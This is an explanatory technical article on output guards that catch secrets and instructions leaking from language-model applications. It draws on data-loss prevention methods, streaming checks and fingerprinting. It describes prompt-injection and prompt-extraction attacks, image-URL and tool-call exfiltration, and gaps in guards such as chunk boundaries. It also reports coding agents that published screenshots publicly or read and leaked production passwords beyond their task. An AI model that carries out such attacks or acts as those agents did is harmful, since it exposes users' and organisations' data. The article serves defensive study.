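# Monitoring the output of language-model systems for leaked secrets and instructions

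## What output monitoring is and what it took from data-loss prevention

Output monitoring means inspecting what a software system is about to send out and stopping or reporting anything that should stay inside. In an application built on a large language model, a program called an output guard runs outside the model and checks each piece of output before a person receives it or other software acts on it. The guard looks for material such as hidden instructions, passwords, keys and other people's data. Many of the methods come from data-loss prevention (DLP), which organisations have used since the early 2000s to keep confidential data from leaving by email or over the web.

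For example, the developer of a shop's customer-support chatbot might write a page of instructions about tone, refunds and how to look up an order, and include the key to the order database. The model receives this page before every customer message, but customers aren't shown it. A customer then asks the chatbot for its instructions, and the model writes a reply containing the whole page, including the key. A guard that monitors the model's output checks the reply for the key, finds it, and sends the customer a refusal instead.

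The page of instructions is the system prompt. The key is a credential, a string that grants access, such as a password, a private key or an API key (which one program presents to another). The system prompt is only part of the context, which is all the text the model can read when it answers, including the conversation so far, documents the application has retrieved, and tool call results. A tool call is output that the model writes for software, in the form of a structured request, such as one to look up an order number. The application carries out the request and adds the result to the context.

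Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, found a real case similar to the shop's chatbot. A popular travel-planning application had the key to a map service, Amap, in its system prompt. They tested 1,200 public applications, 200 on each of six commercial platforms, and 1,064 leaked their system prompts. Keys and other access secrets appeared in 1.6% of the leaking applications, or about 17. When they could not get a developer to confirm a leak, they counted one if the same content came back in at least seven of ten repeats and two reviewers agreed. A model that invented the same plausible instructions every time would pass that test, so the total may be somewhat too high.

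### Why a model repeats what it can read

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token can depend on anything in the context. The model can draw on the database key there in much the same way as on the customer's question. Messages carry role labels such as "system" and "user", but nothing in the architecture keeps the roles apart. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) describes these labels as conventions that a model learns in training.

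Prompt injection exploits this with text that gets a model to follow instructions its operator did not give. The user may type the text (direct injection), or someone may hide it in material that the model reads later (indirect injection). Serpa and colleagues recount an indirect case from 2025, in which a developer asked an AI assistant to check the open issues (public bug reports) on a GitHub project. One issue contained planted instructions, which led the assistant to publish data from the developer's private repositories even though the developer had asked for nothing improper.

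The name "prompt injection" echoes SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers largely fixed that by passing the user's text to the database separately from the command. Language models, however, enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns* quotes the official behind the post, who sees a good chance that nobody will ever fix the problem "in the same way".

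Developers often respond by adding a line that tells the model not to reveal its prompt. About 52% of the leaking applications that Yang and colleagues found had such a line, so the line is not enough to prevent leaks. The figure doesn't show how much the line helps, because the researchers could not see the prompts that did not leak.

Serpa and colleagues studied the same question in 363 models under controlled conditions. Each model got a system prompt containing a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it in any form. An AI agent, steered by a human researcher, then tried to extract the code, and succeeded with 296 of the models. Of the other 67, 50 were still pending and the researchers had discarded 17, so none has been shown to resist extraction. The researchers counted one exact match as success. The result therefore shows that a persistent attacker can extract the code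 once, which would be enough to steal a credential, but it is weak evidence of how often an ordinary user would succeed. The code was also meaningless, and the researchers do not claim that models would reveal a recognisable password as readily.

Why does the instruction lose? Yang and colleagues looked for an answer in attention, the set of weights with which a model draws on earlier tokens as it produces the next one. They measured the share of attention that goes to the protective instruction and not to the attacker's query:

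$$\mathrm{DAR} = \frac{A_{\text{def}}}{A_{\text{def}} + A_{\text{adv}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{def}}$ is the average attention on the instruction's tokens and $A_{\text{adv}}$ is the average on the query's. Successful extractions tended to have a lower ratio from the first token of the reply onwards. The raw scores differed only slightly, but the softmax, which exponentiates the scores and rescales them to sum to one, widened the gap sharply. These measurements show a correlation, and they come from three open models of seven or eight billion parameters, which are small and old by 2026 standards. The researchers also trained an addition to the prompt that pulls attention back to the instruction, and it reduced leakage. But they trained it to produce refusals as well, so that result does not isolate attention as the cause. On this account, a protective instruction is one of several influences on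 the output and a strong enough query can outweigh it, whereas enforcement would have to hold regardless of what the model computes.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that ranks software risks, advises developers in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* not to treat the system prompt as a secret or a security control, and to keep credentials out of it. The shop could easily comply by having the application hold the database key and attach it to each lookup, so that the key never enters the model's context. But customers' order records still have to enter the context for the chatbot to be useful. OWASP's list has since moved beyond the system prompt, with the 2026 edition widening "System Prompt Leakage" into "Hidden Context Exposure", according to Akamai.

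### Checking the request, training the model, inspecting the reply

An input check judges the request before the model answers. The detector in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) classifies each query on its own, which is fast and takes little compute, and its designers expect it to work on naive attempts. But it has to infer a leak from the wording of a question. When Yang and colleagues ran DataSentinel, a detector built for prompt injection, on their set of extraction queries, it caught only 38.3% of them, because a request for the instructions often looks nothing like an attempt to hijack the model. In the GitHub case, the user's request was innocent, so a check on that request alone would have found nothing. Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* therefore pairs input screening with careful handling of untrusted content that arrives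 through tools.

Developers can train a model on conflicting instructions so that it learns to prioritize the system prompt over the user's instructions. Serpa and colleagues cite earlier work in which this training made models more robust. It can make leaks less likely, but OWASP warns that it doesn't guarantee they will be prevented.

An output guard can check directly whether the secret is in the text about to be sent, which other methods can only predict. It doesn't need to know how an attack works, so it can catch a leak whether the request was direct, disguised or hidden in a poisoned document. It can also catch accidental leaks, as when a model answers an ordinary question by quoting too much of an internal file. The guard can hold a copy of the secret and compare the output against it. If it does this by plain string matching, users can't persuade it to ignore a match.

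Some guards are more complex. Mastra's *System prompt scrubber*, a component for developers, passes the model's output in batches to a second language model, which looks for hidden instructions. The scrubber then replaces what it finds with a placeholder. Such a guard can recognise more than a fixed string, but the second model, like the first, reads text that an attacker may have shaped. Serpa and colleagues recommend deterministic checks outside the model and advise against leaving any consequential decision to a language-model judge alone.

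Anthropic's *Reduce prompt leak* tells developers to try output screening before they add protective wording to a prompt, because the extra wording complicates the model's task and can make its answers worse. It adds that no method is foolproof.

### Data-loss prevention

Firewalls and passwords keep strangers out of a network, but they don't stop an employee with proper access from emailing the wrong spreadsheet. In 2006, Cedric Bennett described a tool for catching such leaks to university administrators in EDUCAUSE's *Do You Know Where Your Data Are?*. The tool, which had been available for only a few years, examined traffic just before it left the institution and either reported or stopped whatever looked sensitive. Bennett likened it to a reverse firewall. Pharmaceutical and software companies adopted it first, to avoid accidentally losing intellectual property. It was later used to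 protect health records and personal identity data.

By the next year the technology had at least seven names, which Rich (2007) listed in *Understanding and Selecting a Data Loss Prevention (DLP/CMF/CMP) Solution* before settling on DLP. Large security vendors were by then entering the market by buying specialist companies, and Internet News' *Data Loss Prevention Software Goes Interactive* reported that Symantec was willing to pay $350 million for one of them, Vontu. Rich defined DLP by its analysis of content under central policies, and divided the work according to where the data is. Data at rest is in storage, where a DLP product might find card numbers on a server that should not hold them. Data in motion is crossing the network in emails, messages and web traffic. Data in use is data that someone is working with on their own machine, for instance copying it to a USB stick. In this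 scheme an output guard is a control on data in motion, placed where the data leaves a single application.

In a companion post, Rich (2007), in *Understanding and Selecting a DLP Solution*, compared content to a letter and context to its envelope: sender, recipient, size, time. (This is a different sense of "context" from the model's.) Opening the letter was the hard part, and he named seven families of technique for it:

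- Rules and regular expressions find text of a given shape, such as a 16-digit number that passes the card checksum.
- Database fingerprinting, or exact data matching, looks for actual values from a customer database.
- Exact file matching compares a hash, a short code computed from the data, of a whole file.
- Partial document matching compares hashes of overlapping passages, and so can recognise one pasted paragraph.
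- Statistical analysis flags text that resembles a body of confidential documents.
- Conceptual or lexicon methods combine dictionaries and rules to find an idea, such as insider trading.
- Categories are ready-made sets of rules for common kinds of regulated data.

In practice, deployments used a much narrower range of methods than those listed. Securosis' *The Dirty Little Secret Of DLP* (2007) gives an analyst's rough estimate, not a survey result, that 80–90% of deployments relied mostly or wholly on regular expressions.

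Rich called these products highly effective against accidents and bad business processes, but thought they were at least a few years away from stopping a knowledgeable attacker. He did not consider this a great drawback, since most of the risk came from accidents. Four years later, in an interview for *A Look at DLP* (Connolly, 2011), he still said that organisations which installed DLP mostly found carelessness and poor procedure behind their leaks. *Enterprise data breach* (Cheng, Liu and Yao, 2017) reviewed a further decade of research and concluded that DLP works against accidental, plain-text leaks but is fundamentally unable to identify encrypted or obfuscated ones.

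### A sender that can rewrite anything

The old division between careless staff and skilled attackers does not carry over well to language models. Disguising a document to get it past a filter used to take an insider with a motive and some skill. Now a stranger can ask a model to restate, summarise or translate whatever it reads. Models also rephrase without being asked when they answer ordinary questions, so even an accidental leak may share few words with the original. Plain-text leaks, which DLP handled best, are therefore a smaller part of the problem.

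It is also harder to distinguish using a secret from leaking it. Anthropic gives a sample system prompt for a financial assistant that contains a company's own formula for EBITDA (a measure of earnings) and an instruction never to mention it. The assistant has to use the formula to do its job. In the sample exchange, a user supplies revenue of $100 million, costs of $40 million and $30 million, and stock compensation of $5 million, and the model correctly answers $35 million. Revenue minus the two costs is $30 million, so the user can work out that the formula adds back the $5 million of stock compensation. The reply reveals the formula even though it follows the instruction and contains no wording that a filter would catch.

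However, an application's developer knows things that a DLP administrator seldom did. Partial document matching requires knowing exactly which documents to protect, but Bennett's universities had copies of sensitive data scattered across machines that nobody had listed. An application assembles the model's context itself, so its guard can keep a copy of everything the model was given before answering. If the application is a chatbot without tools, the guard has little to monitor besides the reply.

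### Counting a guard's errors

A guard can miss a leak or flag a harmless output, so describing both kinds of error takes more than one number. Suppose it inspects 1,000 replies, of which 50 contain a leak.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless replies | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of real leaks that the guard flags (40 of 50, or 80%). The false positive rate is the share of harmless outputs that it flags (19 of 950, or 2%). Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are real leaks (40 of 59, or about 68%). Precision falls as leaks get rarer, even if the guard stays the same.

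Recall alone means little, because a guard that blocked every reply would score 100%. Yang and colleagues found a milder form of this problem when they tested PromptKeeper, an output detector, on Llama-2-7B. It cut the average leak score to 2.58 on a ten-point scale, compared with 5.37 to 6.08 for protective wording. But the usefulness of ordinary answers fell to 3.99 out of ten, compared with more than 7 for protective wording, and the researchers attributed the drop to false positives.

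An operator can estimate precision by having someone read the flagged replies. Recall is harder to estimate, because the missed leaks are among the 941 replies that went through, and finding them means reading those too. Testers therefore usually measure recall on test sets in which they already know where the leaks are.

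## Listing the secrets and the ways out

An output guard checks only for what its operator has listed, and only on the routes where the operator has installed it. Setting one up therefore starts with listing everything sensitive that the model can read and every route by which its output leaves the application.

### What the model can read

Most of the sensitive material in a model's context is credentials, personal or customer data, business documents, or instructions. For each kind, the operator needs to know how much harm a leak would do and whether the material has to be in the context.

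A leaked credential does damage at once because anyone who has it can use it, though the operator can cancel it and issue another. The model almost never needs to see a credential, because the application can add it to a request after the model has written the request, as with the shop's database key. A credential in the context is usually a mistake to correct, but a guard should still look for credentials because some get there unplanned. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* describes users accidentally entering credentials and financial data that later appear in the model's interactions with users.

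Nobody can cancel a home address or a medical history, so a leak of personal data is permanent, and it may harm people who never used the application. The model still needs some of this data. The shop's chatbot needs an order record to answer a question about a late parcel, but only the record of the customer who is asking. That customer is allowed to see the record, so a guard has to check who will receive a reply as well as what it contains. The shop can reduce the risk by having its database return only the logged-in customer's orders. Such separation can fail in systems that search documents for many customers at once. SC Media, in an article produced with OWASP, warns that an attacker may still infer information about other customers' documents, even if the system checks who is logging in.

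Business documents vary most in how much harm a leak would do. One folder may hold both a public returns policy and a private draft contract. To answer a question well, the model has to draw on the relevant passages, though it seldom needs the whole file. A guard cannot distinguish a leak from an answer until the operator decides how much quotation is acceptable.

Instructions have to be in the context for every reply. They include the system prompt and the descriptions of the tools the model may call, with their names and parameters. *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, a guide from the training company SecureFlag, recommends giving the model only the tools each task needs and keeping access rules out of the tool descriptions. People disagree about how much harm a leak of instructions does, and the largest measurement of leaked prompts helps show how much the answer matters.

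### What 1,200 applications gave away

Yang and colleagues drew their 1,200 applications from OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe, and agent-building platforms run by ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. They chose them to cover a range of popularity, functions and categories, so the sample doesn't reflect how common each kind of application is. They took their extraction queries from open-source security communities, where anyone can find them. A program sent each query to each application ten times, and the researchers then confirmed leaks with the developers or by the consistency test described earlier.

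The share of applications that leaked ranged from 81% on one platform to 93.5% on another, and was 88.7% overall. The researchers did not disclose which platform had which rate. An application counted as leaking if a single query worked reliably, so these rates measure how many applications leak to someone with a list of known queries, not how often an application leaks in ordinary use. All the applications were open to the public, and the rate for companies' internal assistants might be higher or lower.

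The researchers then sorted the contents of the leaked prompts. The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages, and one prompt can appear in several rows.

| Content of the leaked prompt | Share of leaking applications | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Task descriptions and operating rules | 100% | 1,064 |
| Workflow details, such as tool names and parameters | 5.1% | 54 |
| Private documents from a knowledge base | 4.7% | 50 |
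| The developer's name, phone number or other personal details | 2.9% | 31 |
| Access secrets | 1.6% | 17 |
| Rules for defending the model against attacks | 0.8% | 9 |

The "access secrets" category includes private service addresses and system identifiers as well as keys, so fewer than 17 applications may have leaked something that would give an outsider access. The five smaller categories add up to 15.1%, so at least 84.9% of the leaking prompts contained only the application's own instructions. Whether the headline figure is alarming depends mostly on whether those instructions were worth protecting.

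### Whether instructions are worth protecting

Yang and colleagues call system prompts a critical form of intellectual property. Every leaked prompt contained enough information for someone to reconstruct or clone what the application does. On the GPT Store and Poe, an application is often little more than its system prompt, so anyone who copies the prompt has most of the product.

In 2025, OWASP took the position that a system prompt is neither a secret nor a security control. It argued that people who never see the exact wording will still work out many of the restrictions by using the application and watching how it responds. It attributed the real fault to storing credentials where they don't belong and leaving access checks to the model. One of its examples is a bank's chatbot whose prompt states limits of $5,000 a day on transactions and $10,000 on loans. OWASP warns that an attacker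 who learns these limits could get around them, but this would work only if the chatbot were enforcing them. If the bank's transaction software rejects a $6,000 transfer whatever the chatbot writes, knowing the limit would not help an attacker exceed it.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, since OWASP is concerned with security and Yang and colleagues largely with commercial value. A developer can build the application so that a leaked prompt doesn't compromise its security, and still want to make copying slower. The guard then protects a business advantage, which the developer can weigh against the annoyance of false alarms. The platforms differ on how serious the leaks are. All six acknowledged the researchers' reports, but only Alibaba and Baidu gave the leaks a formal rating, of medium severity. OpenAI states in its public policy that model safety issues fit poorly into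 a bug bounty programme because they aren't discrete bugs that somebody can fix directly.

Some prompts contain no credential but help an attacker reach one. Yang and colleagues cite a disclosed flaw in Windsurf, a coding agent. Attackers could use what they had learned from its leaked prompt to misuse a poorly protected tool and extract sensitive configuration files. The defence rules in the last row of the table carry a similar risk, because an attacker who reads them learns when the model will refuse.

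OWASP (2026) moved towards this view of exposure in its *Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, published in August. Its wider entry, "Hidden Context Exposure", ranks eighth, whereas "System Prompt Leakage" ranked seventh on the previous list. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's commentary that quotes the document, explains that the new entry covers tool descriptions, retrieved policy text and anything else in the context that users can't see. The entry treats exposure mainly as something that makes other attacks worse. Severity ranges from informational to critical, and SecureFlag puts embedded credentials at the critical end, along with applications that rely on hidden text to control permissions.

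OWASP now tells developers to assume that hidden context is discoverable and to treat none of it as secret. Developers can follow that advice by removing credentials and not relying on the secrecy of instructions. It doesn't work for the shop's order records, which have to be in the context but stay confidential from other customers. OWASP covers such data in a separate entry, "Sensitive Information Disclosure", which it ranks second. The ranking gives three-quarters of the weight to a vote of practitioners and one-quarter to a collection of 7,714 recorded incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. According to Invicti, this was the only entry on which the vote and the incidents fully agreed. An output guard is therefore most needed for customer data and confidential documents, because the developer can't just remove them from the context.

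### The ways out

Developers often place a guard on the final reply, since that is where a chatbot's output becomes visible. An application that can display images, call tools or write files can also leak secrets through those actions.

| Way out | Who can receive the secret | What a guard on the final reply can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Complete reply | The user | All of it |
| Streamed reply | The user, piece by piece | All of it, but possibly after the user has seen it |
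| Link or image that loads by itself | The owner of the outside server | The address, if the guard reads the raw text before display |
| Tool-call arguments | The service behind the tool | Nothing |
| Files and software packages | Anyone who gets the file | Nothing |
| Commits (saved changes to code) | Anyone who can read the repository | Nothing |
| Logs | Staff and outside logging services | Nothing that the log recorded earlier |
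| Screenshots | Anyone who can open the image | Nothing |

A chat window can leak text when it loads an image. The model writes the image's address, and the window fetches the picture without waiting for a click. This request sends the address, and any data in it, to the server's owner. Wiz's *OWASP LLM top 10* describes an attack in which injected text made Microsoft's Copilot send out secrets in this general way, without any action by the user. Microsoft patched the flaw in May 2025. A guard would miss such a leak if it checked only the words a person will read, so it has to inspect the raw text, including addresses, before the window displays it. The 2026 OWASP list includes displays that automatically fetch outside content as an exfiltration channel. It also covers terminals and code editors, which can act on control sequences in the text they show.

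A tool call takes effect when the application carries it out, often well before the model writes its final reply. The GitHub assistant described earlier published private data through its tools, so checking only its final reply would not have prevented the leak. To catch this, a guard has to sit between the model and the tools and check each call's arguments and destination. The destination matters because the shop may properly send a customer's address to a courier but to nobody else. Limiting the destinations is a separate control.

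Logs are easy to overlook as a way for secrets to leak because they serve a defensive purpose. SecureFlag recommends recording attempts to extract hidden context and reviewing the model's output. If the application writes its log before the guard removes a secret, the user won't see the secret, but a copy will remain in the log. The log then needs its own filter and limits on who can read it.

### Coding agents that leaked by accident

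Coding agents use many of these exits at once, and several leaked data in 2026 without an attacker's involvement. *PixelLeak*, published in September by the security company Glow, reported the largest case, in which more than 13,000 internal images from developers at over 300 organisations appeared on public GitHub pages.

Developers had asked their agents to change some code and attach before-and-after screenshots to the pull request, which is a proposed change awaiting review. Heaton (2026), in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself*, attributes the leak to a limitation of GitHub's command-line program, which could add text to a pull request but not attach images. A person would drag the image into a browser window, but the agents worked in a terminal, so they created a new public repository, uploaded the screenshots there, and linked to them from the private pull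 request. Some of the images showed customer billing records and an internal payments console. Glow reproduced the behaviour in a laboratory, where the agent's recorded reasoning matched this explanation.

A guard on the agent's final reply would have found a summary of the work and perhaps a harmless-looking link. Scanning the company's own repositories wouldn't have helped much either, because 93% of the cases were under an employee's personal username. Heaton adds that the scanners that catch passwords pasted into code don't look inside pictures. A guard could most easily have intervened at the tool call that created a public repository, which was suspicious whatever the pictures contained.

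In April, TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) described a leak through files. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could leave API keys in a hidden directory inside a project. If the developer then published the project as a package without excluding that directory, the package included the keys along with the source code. Because the agent only stored the secret and a person released it later, even a guard on every message and tool call might have had nothing to inspect when the project was published, so the package itself had to be checked.

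Udinmwen (2026) reported a third case in November in *'I leaked secrets'*. A coding assistant could not find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all the variables on the machine and leaked production passwords and HR tokens. It had repeatedly read entire configuration files over ten sessions. No developer had put those passwords in a prompt. The inventory for an agent therefore has to include everything its permissions let it open, which is usually far more than its developer meant it to use.

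### Inspecting a reply while it streams

Chat applications usually display a reply while the model is still writing it, so the user doesn't face an empty screen. This makes inspection harder, because nobody can take back text that has reached the user. To prevent a leak, the guard has to buffer some text and check it before sending it on.

A monitor that checks text in pieces also has to catch a secret split across two pieces, since neither contains the whole secret. The usual remedy is to include the end of the previous piece in each check. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* describes how NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding such checks, does this. By default, the toolkit divides a reply into chunks of 200 tokens and includes the last 50 tokens of each chunk in the next check.

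Suppose the shop's chatbot repeats a 40-token passage of its system prompt in tokens 180 to 219 of a reply. The first check covers tokens 1 to 200, which include only the first 21 tokens of the passage. If the detector needs the whole passage for a match, it finds nothing. The second check covers tokens 151 to 400, which include the whole passage, so the detector flags it. Without the overlap, the second check would have started at token 201 and missed the leak.

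An overlap of $o$ tokens guarantees that any passage of up to $o + 1$ tokens will appear whole in at least one check. With NVIDIA's default that is 51 tokens. For a longer passage of $L$ tokens, up to the 250 that one check can hold, the detector never has the whole passage in view for

$$\frac{L - 51}{200}$$

of the possible starting positions. A 100-token passage would escape about a quarter of the time (49 positions in 200). A detector that recognises fragments depends less on the overlap.

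NeMo Guardrails can detect the passage too late to prevent the leak, because by default it sends each chunk to the user before checking it. In the example, the customer would have all 400 tokens, including the complete passage, by the time the second check failed and the toolkit ended the stream with an error. The developer can change one setting to make the toolkit check each chunk before sending it. The customer would still receive 21 of the passage's 40 tokens, because the first chunk passes its check and the toolkit sends all of it. If the passage had started at token 162, the customer would have received 39 of its tokens.

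The overlap lets a check reread earlier text but does not delay that text's release. To withhold every part of a 40-token passage, a guard would have to hold the last 39 tokens of each chunk until the next check cleared them. After checking the first 200 tokens, it would release tokens 1 to 161. The first check would cover all of a passage starting at token 161, which would end at token 200, and no part of a passage starting later would have been released.

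Buffering and checking delay the output. If the model writes 50 tokens a second, for example, a 200-token chunk takes four seconds to fill, and the user sees nothing until then. Both of NVIDIA's modes have this delay, because the toolkit fills the buffer before it either sends or checks the text. Sending first saves only the time the check takes. For a string match, that may be a few milliseconds, which is too little to justify the default of sending first when protecting a known secret. The saving is much larger if the check is a call to another language model.

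Smaller chunks shorten the first wait but require more checks. NVIDIA's sample settings for low delay use 50-token chunks, which would fill in one second, with a 20-token overlap. A 1,000-token reply then needs 20 checks instead of the default five, and only passages of up to 21 tokens are guaranteed to appear whole in a single check. The sample settings for maximum safety use 300-token chunks with a 75-token overlap and check each chunk before sending it, so the first wait is six seconds plus the time for the check.

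Amazon's Bedrock service holds text back by default, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. Its alternative mode sends text immediately and checks it in the background, but can't mask sensitive information. For agents built on Bedrock, AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) gives a default interval of 50 characters between checks. A guard that looked for exact matches in separate 50-character pieces, with no overlap, would miss a 40-character key 78% of the time, because the key would fit inside one piece from only 11 of the 50 possible starting positions. Bifrost, a gateway between applications and models, avoids splitting secrets when it applies Bedrock's checks to output, because it collects the whole response first. At 50 tokens a second, the user would wait 20 seconds for a 1,000-token reply.

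### Who causes the leak

The same secret can leak by accident or be extracted by a curious user, a persistent attacker, or a third party who plants text for the model to read. These leaks tend to take different routes, and a guard that works well against one may be nearly useless against another.

In an accidental leak, the secret often appears in its original form because nobody is trying to get past the guard. Simple matching detects such secrets well, so the main difficulty is having a check on the route they take. PixelLeak was harder because the secrets were in pictures.

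A curious user asks the chatbot for its instructions, perhaps with a query copied from a website. Yang and colleagues' results on public platforms suggest that this takes little skill, since they relied on queries that other people had already published. The leak, usually of the system prompt, appears in the reply, where a guard is well placed to stop it. A user who is only curious will probably give up after a few refusals.

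The third party uses indirect prompt injection and never converses with the application. The reply goes to the user whose request led the model to the planted text, so the third party needs another way to get the data out, such as an image URL or a tool call. It can target anything the user's session can access, including private files it could not open directly. A guard on the visible reply gives the least protection against this kind of attacker.

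It is hard to tell how common these attacks are. OWASP found that prompt injection, direct and indirect together, would have dropped out of its top ten if the ranking had used only recorded incidents. It attributes the low count to security teams' defensive work, which keeps successful attacks out of public databases. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if the attacks were rare or victims failed to notice them.

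A persistent attacker has the application's public interface and plenty of time. Yang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows nothing of the system prompt or the model's internals, but can send unlimited queries, read every answer and try again. Repetition changes what a guard's recall is worth. If a guard catches 95% of leaks and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ leaks gets through is

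$$1 - 0.95^n$$

which passes one half at 14 attempts and reaches 92% at 50. Real attempts aren't independent. A guard that blocks one phrasing may block all similar ones, which favours the defender, while an attacker who studies the refusals can improve with each try. For a customer list, a single success may expose only a few records. For a credential it exposes everything the credential unlocks, so a recall that would be respectable against accidents gives little reason to leave a key in the context.

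## Matching text that is known in advance

A guard that has a copy of the protected text can compare each reply with it in several ways. These methods differ mainly in how much a leaked copy can be changed and still match the original. Methods that allow more change usually also match more harmless text.

### Exact strings and exact records

The simplest check searches the reply for an exact copy of the protected text (a substring match). This works well for the shop's database key, because a long random key almost never appears by chance and a copy with a wrong character won't open the database. It works badly for a page of instructions, because it misses a copy that lacks a single comma. The guard can ignore such small differences by normalising both texts before comparing them, for instance by converting them to lower case and removing spaces and punctuation.

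A table of customer records is harder to protect, because it holds many values and the guard's copy of it could also be stolen. Data loss prevention (DLP) products handle this with exact data matching, which Microsoft's *Learn about exact data match based sensitive information types* describes for the Purview suite. An administrator prepares a table with one row per person and chooses a primary field, such as the US social security number. The software adds a random string (a salt) to the values, hashes them, and uploads only the hashes. To scan a message, it looks for anything with the right pattern, here nine digits, then hashes each candidate and checks whether the table contains that hash. A nine-digit part number that matches nobody in the table therefore causes no alarm. If there is a match, the software checks the nearby text for supporting values, such as the person's surname or date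 of birth, and each one it finds raises the confidence level of the match.

Hashing protects the table only partly. There are just a billion nine-digit numbers, so a thief who had both the hashes and the salt could try them all.

The table can hold up to 100 million rows, and the administrator can refresh it daily, but it will still lack any order placed since the last refresh. The shop's application could avoid that gap by giving the guard each record when it retrieves the record for the model, except the record of the customer who is asking.

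### Counting shared runs of words

For longer text, the guard can break the protected passage into n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) and count how many of them occur in the reply. Broder (1997), in *On the resemblance and containment of documents*, called the resulting fraction containment:

$$\text{containment} = \frac{\text{n-grams shared with the reply}}{\text{n-grams in the protected text}}$$

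Suppose the shop's system prompt includes the sentence "Never offer a refund above fifty pounds without asking a human supervisor." It has 12 words and therefore eight 5-grams, from "never offer a refund above" to "without asking a human supervisor". If the model repeats the sentence but writes "50" for "fifty", the five 5-grams that include that word no longer match. Three still do, so containment falls from 100% to 37.5%.

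The guard's threshold determines whether it flags the altered sentence. The last column of this table shows a harmless reply, "I can't change a delivery address without asking a human supervisor", which happens to share one 5-gram.

| Rule | Exact copy (8 of 8) | "50" for "fifty" (3 of 8) | Harmless reply (1 of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag any shared 5-gram | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
| Flag at 25% or more | Flagged | Flagged | Let through |
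| Flag at 50% or more | Flagged | Let through | Let through |

The 25% rule does best here, but changing two words in the right places would leave no matching 5-grams, and then no threshold would help. Shorter runs of words tolerate more changes. Seven of the sentence's ten 3-grams survive the change to "50", but none of its five 8-grams do. However, unrelated English texts often share three-word phrases, so a guard that uses 3-grams needs a higher threshold.

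A guard should score each sentence or short passage of the system prompt separately and act on the highest score. If it measures containment for a whole 600-word prompt, a perfect copy of the example sentence scores only 8 out of 596, or 1.3%. Broder also defined resemblance, which divides the number of shared n-grams by the number of distinct n-grams in the two texts combined. Resemblance works for finding duplicate documents but not for finding leaks. If the whole sentence appears in a 300-word reply, its containment is 100% but the resemblance is under 3%.

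### Fingerprints for large collections

A text has almost as many n-grams as words. A 1,000-word system prompt has 996 5-grams, which take only about 8 kilobytes at eight bytes per hash, but an index of every n-gram in a company's document store can be larger than the documents. Fingerprinting saves space by hashing the n-grams and keeping only a sample of the hashes.

Two copies of a passage must yield the same sample of hashes, wherever the passage sits in a document. Broder, who calls n-grams shingles, chose hashes by their value. Choosing them by position, such as keeping every fiftieth hash, fails because one extra word at the start shifts all the positions. In one version, he kept a fixed number of the smallest hashes. This gives each document a sketch of 300 to 800 bytes, but it only shows whether two whole documents are alike. To find a short text inside a long one, he kept the hashes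 divisible by a chosen number.

Divisibility leaves gaps, however. Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken (2003), in *Winnowing*, tried it on 500,000 web pages, keeping hashes divisible by 50, and found a stretch of 29,983 characters without a single fingerprint. Anyone could have copied that stretch undetected. Their own method, winnowing, closes the gaps:

1. Remove spaces, punctuation and capitals.
2. Hash every run of k characters.
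3. Slide a window of w hashes along the text, one position at a time, and keep the smallest hash in each window (the rightmost one if there is a tie).

The smallest hash in one window is usually still the smallest in the next, so the method keeps few hashes. In the paper's example, sliding a window of four hashes along a sequence of 17 selects five. For random hashes and a window of w hashes, the fraction kept is about 2/(w + 1). Since every window contributes a hash, any shared run of at least w + k − 1 characters always produces a match. Runs shorter than k characters are never matched, which filters out common words and idioms.

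On the web pages, Schleimer and colleagues used runs of 50 characters and windows of 100 hashes, which guarantees a match on any shared run of 149 characters, or roughly 25 to 30 words. Keeping only hashes divisible by a fixed number, at the same density, would miss a given run of that length about 13.5% of the time. Winnowing kept 38.5 million of 1.94 billion hashes. At eight bytes each, this reduces storage from 15.5 gigabytes to about 310 megabytes, not counting the record of where each fingerprint came from.

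The guard can check a reply quickly because it looks up each of the reply's hashes in an index. The time this takes depends on the length of the reply and hardly at all on the number of protected documents. *Content-based data leakage detection using extended fingerprinting* (Shapira, Shapira and Shabtai, 2013) reports checking about 3 million characters a second on an ordinary desktop computer. At that speed, checking a 5,000-character reply takes less than two milliseconds.

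These methods are unreliable for short secrets. A 40-character key contains no run of 50 characters, so winnowing with those settings can never match it, and a four-word passphrase has no 5-grams. Even when a short text yields a few hashes, the sample may include none of them, and Broder warned that containment estimates for very short documents are error-prone for this reason. The guard therefore needs a separate list of short secrets to match exactly. Exact matching of a four-digit PIN will produce false matches, because the same digits appear by chance in prices and order numbers, so the guard also needs supporting evidence nearby, as in exact data matching.

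### Fuzzy string distance

Fuzzy matching compares two texts character by character and measures how much editing it would take to turn one into the other. Changing "fifty" to "50" barely affects the score. One common measure doubles the number of characters that two texts share in the same order and divides by their combined length. On this measure the altered refund rule scores 95 out of 100, although most of the original's 5-grams no longer appear in it.

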